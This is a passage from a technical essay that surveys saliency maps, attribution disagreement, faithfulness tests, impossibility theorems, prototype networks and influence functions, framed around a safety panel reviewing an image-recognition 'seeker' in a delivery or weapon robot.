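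| Method | Either is enough, $\max(a,b)$ | Both are needed, $\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, all pictures count equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, each covered patch cuts a picture's influence to a quarter | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

The LIME results omit LIME's bias toward using few patches. They show that changing a single setting can move LIME's scores most of the way from the Shapley values to the occlusion scores.

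MC/DC testing of an interlock checks, among other things, whether a decision uses "and" or "or", which a reviewer can read directly in source code. Occlusion separates the two networks in this example, but it would also give 0 to a patch of pavement that neither network used. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network uses. They also describe a case, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$, in which Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ while Shapley values split it equally. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

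### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how common such conflicts are. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction, and paid little attention to differences in the exact scores.

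Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same direction, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. The other is rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

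One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the value of the input, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. One model was a small network that used seven facts about a criminal defendant to predict a risk category. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

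For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. That second figure probably exaggerates how different the maps would look to a person, because two maps can highlight the same face through different pixels. The agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is not very reassuring, because both fit the same kind of additive model.

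In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Thirty-three per cent preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent, 32 per cent chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and 23 per cent said that LIME and SHAP suited data in tables. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was closer to the model. Relying on intuition would be especially dangerous in a safety review, because if the seeker relied on the coat, a misleading map that highlighted the face would look more sensible than an accurate one.

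Settings within one method can cause similar conflicts. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks floods in satellite radar images. They covered squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, or irregular patches that followed the shapes in the image, and filled them in five ways. Some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. Larger squares got higher scores because covering more of an image changes the output more. A common fill is the darkest value in the image, but water looks dark on radar, so covering a patch this way adds something that looks like a flood. Anyone explaining a weapon's radar or infrared seeker would have to consider what the fill resembles in that sensor's images.

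Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree, which would at least show a reviewer where the choice of method hardly matters. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recommends choosing a network design whose explanations are stable under several methods. It reports a variation of 1.3 per cent between methods for one image network and a degradation of 17.3 per cent for another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree. But methods can agree and all be wrong, so training a network for agreement could hide a fault that disagreement might have revealed.

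Explanations also differ between models that give the same answers. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of different kinds of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8 per cent none of the three matched. The explanations may still be accurate, because the models may have used different features. *Non-identifiability of Explanations* found that Grad-CAM maps for image networks agreed much less between networks of different designs than between networks of the same design. The panel would therefore need new maps if the robots' developers switched to a new design, even if it gave the same answers in every test.

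### What a correct map leaves out

Even if the methods agreed and experiments separately confirmed that their maps reflected what the network computes, a map would show where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the map highlights the recipient's head, the network may have used his jawline, his beard, the warmth of his skin in infrared, or some quirk of the simulated pictures. The map can't distinguish these because they occupy much the same pixels. A reviewer tracing the requirement "identify the recipient by his side profile" can check only that the evidence came from the right place.

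Each map also covers only one picture, whereas a line of the interlock's code applies to a whole class of inputs. From a map made in dry weather, a reviewer cannot be certain how the model will behave in rain, or even with the same man a step further to the left. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) finds that an auditor working from individual decisions and their explanations needs more data when each explanation covers a smaller region of inputs. For inputs with many dimensions, these regions are typically so small that the audit is often impossible. This result applies to outside auditors who cannot run the model. A review panel with the weights could make as many maps as it liked, but it would still have to decide which pictures to use.

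A single bad map can still be informative. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a network that reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. They suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep, a specific fault that a developer can investigate and correct. If a map of the seeker highlighted only the coat, the panel would have equally good grounds to send the network back. Maps that highlighted the face would not justify approving it, because the network might also respond to a certain road sign. No map would reveal this unintended function unless the sign happened to be in one of the pictures.

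Maps do better on repeatability. With the same settings, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion should give the same map each time. RISE, LIME and sampled Shapley values involve random choices, but a developer can record the starting point of the random number generator so that others can reproduce the maps. A second reviewer can repeat the work only if she knows all the settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A safety panel would also need to set the method, baseline and patches before the developer makes any maps. Otherwise the developer could try a dozen combinations and submit the map that highlights the face.

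## Whether saliency maps reflect what the model computes

Even if the panel fixes the method and its settings in advance, it doesn't know whether the saliency map depends on what the network learned. This is hard to check because there is usually no right answer to compare the map with. The reviewers need the map because they don't already know what the delivery robots' seeker responds to. Researchers have therefore tested saliency maps by scrambling networks to see whether the maps change, deleting the pixels that the maps mark as important, and training networks to rely on a cue the researchers chose.

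Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used the image networks of that time. Researchers' habit of judging saliency maps by how plausible they look prompted them. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* that researchers still almost always judge maps this way for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture.

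### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and made a new map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects learning should change a great deal. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess at new ones, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

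Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not. In the first test, its maps showed no real change on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. The maps look crisp and convincing, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without using a network.

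Scrambling just the top layers of the network reduced the rank correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps to about zero. But analysts often display these maps as absolute values, and in that form Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird from the original photograph after scrambling several blocks of layers. Someone looking at the map could easily miss that the network no longer worked.

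This matters for the seeker because a warm man against a cold wall has a sharp outline in infrared. A method that behaved like an edge detector would clearly trace his side profile, the feature the network is required to use, even if the network were untrained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, which is closer to a seeker's job.

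Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures alone can make a saliency method fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map and a map of outlines will both highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the two maps would differ, and Guided Backprop passed the check on these tasks. In one task, each picture placed photographs from two groups of objects side by side, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. In their examples, both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the picture for an untrained one.

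The test's scoring is also flawed because it favors maps that change, and random noise changes completely every time. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that uninformative noise scores close to the best possible result. Gradients in this kind of network resemble noise, which may account for some of their success on the test.

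Scrambling the top layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer in one of these networks, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, so an accurate map should also have stayed similar. In a different test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result.

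Neither reply defends maps that ignore the network. Binder and colleagues recommend scrambling as a yes-or-no check, but not as a way to rank methods. A panel could run this check with little effort by using the same program to make maps for the seeker and for a scrambled copy. If the two sets look alike, the maps are probably worthless as evidence about the seeker. The pictures should contain several people, because a lone man against a wall would reintroduce the problem Yona and Greenfeld identified.

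### Removing the important pixels

Deleting the pixels that a saliency map marks as important should make the network less accurate if the map is right. This is a weak test, because deleting almost any pixels makes the network less accurate. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on the blanked photographs reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the first network had failed largely because the blanked photographs were unlike anything in its training data.

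Their procedure, remove and retrain, avoids this problem. The researchers make a map for every picture in the training and test sets, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with an average colour, train five networks from scratch on the altered pictures, and measure their accuracy. The better the map, the further accuracy should fall. They tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, using a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy soon dropped without retraining, wrongly suggesting that the ranking was good. When they retrained, it held until all 12 uninformative inputs, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed.

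Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet and collections of bird and food photographs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every level of removal and on all three collections. They also did no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad did not beat random choice either, but two of its variants beat it by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad uses the variance among those maps. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these two did better, since squaring without averaging helped only a little.

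A reviewer should hesitate before relying on this ranking, because it is based on the accuracy of retrained networks, not the network that produced the maps. Suppose the seeker recognises the recipient by his coat, and an accurate map highlights the coat. If the researchers delete the coat from every picture and train again, the new network may learn his face and do just as well. The map would then score poorly even though it was accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated information can keep accuracy up, and they remove pixels in stages partly to detect such duplication.

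The procedure also seems to reward maps for being blurry. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) both applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and Grad-CAM did well in both. In the 2021 experiment, removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) did not reduce accuracy until 70 per cent of the image's pixels were gone. Smoothing alone raised the results of the paper's own method to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), presented at a machine learning workshop in 2026, finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both this procedure and ROAD, a later alternative that fills the gaps more naturally. Part of Grad-CAM's success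 may therefore come from the coarse grid that makes its maps blurry.

Tests without retraining have not settled the matter. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, the results of these tests depend on the size of the altered pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score for the predicted class or the correct one. The maps have much the same adjustable settings.

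### Planting the answer

Researchers can decide what a network relies on instead of guessing. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) first reassigned the labels of a set of pictures so that the original content no longer predicted them well. They then added a feature that predicted the new labels, such as a watermark. A network that scores highly on these pictures must be using the watermark, so an accurate saliency map must highlight the pixels that the watermark altered.

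Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used pairs of networks for which the relative importance of features was known in advance, and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the whole setting synthetic, so the correct map is known with certainty. It acknowledges that such settings may appear primitive compared with real images and the networks trained on them.

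In all of these experiments, whoever judges the map knows where to look, but a safety panel does not. If the seeker relies on some quirk of the simulator, nobody will warn the panel, because the developers don't know about it either.

### A cue that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal spurious correlations that the user doesn't already know about. They used X-rays of children's hands, which a network sorts into five stages of growth; X-rays of knees graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They added a spurious cue to the training pictures of one class: a hospital's tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

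To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to pictures that the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many it then moved to the class. They called the network spurious if more than 85 per cent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved for every cue and every class. They trained five networks for each condition and made saliency maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.

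When the tag was in the picture, the maps for spurious networks highlighted it, but the maps for normal networks also highlighted it to a surprising degree. The table gives the similarity between each map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A value of 1 means the two maps are identical, unrelated pictures score close to 0, and Adebayo and colleagues treat anything above 0.75 as high.

| Pictures | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
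|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in networks that ignored the tag than in networks that relied on it. A panel that used these maps to judge networks could send a sound one back to its developers, and after a few false alarms the panel might stop taking the maps seriously.

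The blurred background was harder still. Even though the researchers knew it was there, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.31 for the X-rays and 0.29 to 0.35 for the dogs. Zhou and colleagues had also found maps ineffective for cues that are not plainly visible. This is a problem for a network trained mostly on synthetic pictures, because a simulator may well differ from a real camera in sharpness, noise or lighting, and these differences can affect the whole image.

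Adebayo and colleagues also compared spurious and normal networks on ordinary pictures without the cue, to see whether the maps would reveal the problem. For networks trained on tagged hand X-rays, the two sets of maps had a similarity of 0.75 with Guided Backprop and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. They conclude that the maps give no usable warning. The Guided Backprop figure supports this directly, but the others are harder to interpret. They count as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. However, two normal networks with different random starts might differ about as much, and a panel has only one seeker, with no normal version to compare it with.

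This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect in the robots' case. If the panel's pictures came from the same simulator as the training pictures, they would contain the quirk, and a map might highlight it. The reviewers would then have to recognise it as a quirk and know that the map was not a false alarm.

Two other kinds of explanation were little better. TCAV, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user supplies as example pictures, detected the tag and the stripes if the researchers thought to test for them. Its scores for other concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, did not reveal a hidden cue. Rankings of influential training pictures could reveal the tag only if someone chose a tagged picture to explain and then noticed that the top-ranked training pictures also had tags.

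The researchers then gave explanations of the dog networks to 200 people and asked how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told half the groups about possible spurious cues and left the others to find out for themselves. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
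|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating for spurious networks from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so it gives little help to a board that has to approve or reject a weapon. People shown influential training pictures gave normal networks a 3 as well. Only those who had been warned and used TCAV rated the spurious network below the midpoint. About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and none of them was reviewing a weapon, so specialists with more time might do better.

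*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the overall conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation. But even if an explanation contains traces of a hidden cue, a measure might detect differences that a person looking at one network's maps would miss.

To check for a particular cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making saliency maps of pictures that contain the cue, with the maps explaining the class associated with it. But a reviewer who already suspects the coat can test it more directly by putting it on other people and counting how often the seeker's output changes. The researchers identified their spurious networks this way.

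### What the theorems rule out

For some popular methods, better settings cannot fully solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

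The difficulty arises even with one input variable, $x$. Take three models that all output 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, and 1 at the actual input, $x = 2$. The first model's output rises quickly to 1 and then stays level. The second's rises steadily. The third's rises to 1.5 at $x = 1.5$, then falls, and is still falling at $x = 2$. The score for $x$ must equal the change in output from the baseline, so it is 1 for all three. Yet increasing $x$ slightly from 2 would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which model produced it.

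The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the seeker responds to small changes in some feature, and she uses only the feature's score to decide. Let sensitivity be the probability that she correctly reports a response and specificity the probability that she correctly reports none, each for the model on which she does worst. Then, whatever rule she uses to interpret the score,

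$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline extends beyond the small range the reviewer is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in either way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but simple linear models do not, and most methods give the right answer for them.

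The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that a score alone cannot guarantee a correct conclusion unless the reviewer knows something more about the network, but it does not show that Integrated Gradients is wrong about any particular seeker. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods in practice, using ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images. The image results are less damning than they sound, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a panel wants to know about coats and faces.

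The theorem does not rule out other methods. Plain gradients can reliably detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, though removing a whole coat is not a small change. Another option is to run the model many times. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of models whose output changes by more than 1 per cent when the pixels change by 5 per cent, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Repeated runs also provide a test rather than an explanation, and someone has to decide which pixels to vary.

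*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, addresses features that occur together. If the recipient wears the same coat in every training picture, one network may rely mainly on his face and an equally accurate one mainly on his coat. No complete ranking of the features can then be both faithful to each network and the same for both. A developer who retrained the seeker should therefore expect a faithful ranking to change, and a panel should not take an unchanged ranking as a good sign in itself.

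### Small changes and interested suppliers

Two studies cited in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* found that imperceptible changes to an image can also alter its saliency map. Researchers had to search for these changes, so ordinary sensor noise may be less disruptive. Still, a reviewer cannot assume that consecutive video frames that look the same to her would produce the same map.

Choosing a saliency method for its stability alone would be a mistake, because a map of outlines can be very stable without depending on the network at all. Sakib and colleagues measured both faithfulness and stability for segmentation networks and found a trade-off between the two across families of methods, which could not be seen by looking at the maps. They propose combining gradients with the results of altering whole regions of the picture. In their experiments, the combination was more faithful than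 gradients alone, as measured by deleting pixels, and remained stable, but it took more computing.

Developers can also build models whose explanations look harmless even though the models rely on something a reviewer would reject. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 review of earlier work describes post-hoc explanations as "very easily manipulated". This matters in a weapon programme because the supplier trains the network, chooses the tools and produces the maps, and its contract may depend on how the maps look. Even an honest team that keeps adjusting its network until the maps look sensible may end up with a network that still relies on the coat.

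A panel can reduce this conflict of interest by obtaining the weights and making its own maps from pictures the supplier has not seen. That would expose a supplier who had presented only favorable maps, but it might not expose a network built to produce reassuring ones. By contrast, a programmer who hides a function in source code must still leave its instructions in the text.

### Which methods pass

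The main results for individual methods are as follows:

| Method | Scrambled weights or labels | Remove and retrain | Visible tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Worse than random | Finds it, with false alarms | Misses it |
| SmoothGrad | Passes with shuffled labels | No better than random | Finds it, with false alarms | Misses it |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the picture looks similar | Worse than random | Finds it, with false alarms | Misses it |
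| Guided Backprop | Fails in 2018, passes on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks | Worse than random | Finds it best, with the most false alarms | Misses it |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Among the best on small photographs | Not tested | Not tested |

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best in Hooker and colleagues' removal test, but the hidden-cue study did not include them either. Grad-CAM has the best record in the table, perhaps partly because of the bias towards blurry maps. A panel that chose it for the seeker would still not know how well it exposes a cue that nobody suspected.

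## Explanations by example: similar cases, prototypes and influential training data

A saliency map can show that the seeker used the recipient's head, but not which features of the head it used. A reviewer might learn more from other heads that the seeker treats the same way. Several methods choose such examples, some by resemblance and others by their effect on training. Another method creates an example by altering the picture until the network's answer changes.

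### Nearest neighbours

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a new list of numbers. If training has gone well, pictures that lead to the same answer have similar lists in the late layers, even when their pixels differ. To explain an answer, a program computes this list, $h(x)$, for the new picture and for every training picture $x_i$, and returns the training pictures with the smallest distance:

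$$d_i = \lVert h(x) - h(x_i)\rVert$$

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether such neighbours help people more than saliency maps do. They showed 320 members of the public photographs with the label and confidence score that a network had given each one, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the photographs in the pool, half of those because the researchers had altered the pixels very slightly to make it fail. These are the average percentages of correct judgements:

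| Shown with the label | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Score and map of the pixels that best preserve the answer | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Score and map of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Score and three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On everyday photographs, participants who saw neighbours did better than those who saw Grad-CAM maps, by a statistically significant margin. Every participant had also seen three random training pictures of the class, so the benefit seems to come from the neighbours' closeness and not just from seeing examples. The map of the most prominent object, which came from a separate network and took no account of the classifier, did about as well as Grad-CAM. In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, those who saw neighbours averaged 76.7 per cent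 and those who saw Grad-CAM maps 68.0 per cent, though groups of six and five are too small to support a firm conclusion.

With dog breeds, neighbours made people less accurate, apparently because of the altered photographs. On unaltered photographs, people shown neighbours were right 82.9 per cent of the time when results were weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. That is slightly better than the 81.1 per cent from a fixed confidence threshold with no person involved. On altered photographs, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label. The seeker's task is closer to telling dog breeds apart, because some bystanders look much like the recipient from the side.

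Nguyen and colleagues searched for similar training pictures only within the class the network had chosen. If the seeker mistook a bystander for the recipient, the same search would return three pictures of the recipient. A safety panel would do better to search all the training pictures, since the closest match might then be another bystander.

Neighbours can mislead even when the network's answer is right, because the network doesn't use them to reach it. Suppose the list has two numbers, the first for the jaw and the second for the coat, and the seeker's answer depends only on the coat. For a new picture at $(5, 5)$, the program would return a training picture at $(5, 4)$ over one at $(0, 5)$ because the first is closer, even though only the second has the same coat value.

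### Prototypes that do the classifying

In a prototype network, the resemblances determine the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, with some support from the Pentagon's research office. Ordinary convolutional layers turn a picture into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers in each cell. The network also stores ten prototypes for each class, each of them a list of the same length. It compares a prototype $p$ with every cell $z$, converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest:

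$$g_p = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each class.

Training has three stages. The program first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that each picture has a cell close to a prototype of its own class and no cell close to a prototype of another class. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same class, which gives a reviewer an image to look at. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer.

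In one example, a bird's head scored 3.954 for similarity to a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for similarity to a Brewer's sparrow's. The final layer starts with a weight of 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. With those weights, the two similarities would add $3.954 - 0.5 \times 1.447 = 3.23$ to the clay-coloured sparrow's score and subtract 0.53 from the Brewer's sparrow's.

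A reviewer can check that sum as she would check a line of code, and it is part of the calculation that the robot would run. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes. But the numbers in the grid come from layers that nobody can read. "This face looks like that face" explains the result only if the network scores the two faces as similar for reasons a person would recognise.

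Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a prototype can match the wrong part of an image. They trained ProtoPNets to recognise 200 species of bird, then looked for noise, too faint for people to see, that would make a prototype of one part of the bird match another, such as a head matching a stomach. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified pictures, and counted a success if any of their matches moved. They succeeded on 99.5 per cent of pictures with one network and 93.0 per cent with another.

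Someone has to design that noise, so it may be rare in the field. In the other experiment, which needs no attacker, the researchers applied heavy JPEG compression, which shrinks image files, to the training pictures of half the species. One network correctly classified 80 per cent of test pictures compressed in the same pattern, but only 45 per cent of the originals. It had learned to rely on the faint marks that compression leaves. Its explanations did not reveal this, because they still paired one patch of bird with another.

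The robots' developers could easily create the same fault. They set some real photographs of recipients in synthetic clutter, so camera or compression marks might appear only on the recipient. A prototype network would then match the marks, but the panel would see a convincing match between two faces. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes explaining the prototypes themselves, and a reviewer would need something similar here.

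Hoffmann and colleagues also tested remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed pictures cut the success of the noise attack to 34 and 27 per cent, but the networks' accuracy fell from 76 and 80 per cent to 56 and 59. Compressing a random half of all training pictures nearly closed the gap between compressed and original pictures, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. But a developer would think of doing this only if they already suspected that compression was a problem.

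### Removing one number from a mean

A training picture can resemble the input without having affected the network's answer. A developer could measure a picture's effect by removing it, retraining the network and comparing the results, but this would take a new training run for every picture. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining.

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ training items. If one item $z$ counts slightly more, by an amount $\epsilon$, the best weights shift in proportion to $\epsilon$. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, give the rate as

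$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ measures how strongly the item pulls on the weights. The Hessian $H$ is a table that records how sharply the average loss curves, and therefore how much the other data resist. Removing the item amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

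Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a new picture gives the estimated effect on that picture.

A mean can be used to check the formula. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is also the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. For the item 10, the gradient is $4 - 10 = -6$ and the curvature is 1. The estimated shift from removing 10 is $\tfrac14 \times (-6) = -1.5$, which gives a new mean of 2.5. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

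The estimate of −1.5 falls short because it uses the curvature from all four items, and removing one item removes a quarter of that curvature. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining three quarters gives the correct shift of −2. With 1,000 items the same error would be only 0.1 per cent, so one might expect influence functions to work very well on a network with thousands of training pictures.

### Why the gap grows in deep networks

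A straight-line estimate works better for the mean than for a network because the mean's loss has constant curvature and a single minimum, where the calculation starts. A network's loss has many low points, and retraining from a new random start may end in a different one. Its curvature also varies, which makes the estimate go wrong sooner. Developers usually stop training before reaching a low point, so further training would move the weights even if no data were removed.

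A layer with two million weights has a Hessian with four trillion entries, so programs can only approximate its inverse. The loss may also be flat in some directions, which makes the formula undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. The usual fix, called damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature. The analyst again has to choose a setting, and the choice affects the result. In the example of the mean, $\lambda = 1$ would move the estimate from 2.5 to 3.25.

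Basu and colleagues tested influence estimates by removing training items, continuing training without them and comparing the real effects with the estimates. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 weights that read handwritten digits, but 0.22 for a much deeper network with 50 layers. On ImageNet it was below 0.15 for both pictures they tried. The correlation also depended on weight decay, a common training option that discourages large weights. For a tiny network, it was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined such experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and consider the reason for the fragility still unclear.

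The ImageNet figure may reflect the retraining as much as the estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for longer on all the data, the loss on one of the two pictures fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of one photograph among 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. Instead of asking what a retrained network would do, they take the finished weights $\theta^s$ and ask how they would shift to undo the item's effect while disturbing everything else as little as possible:

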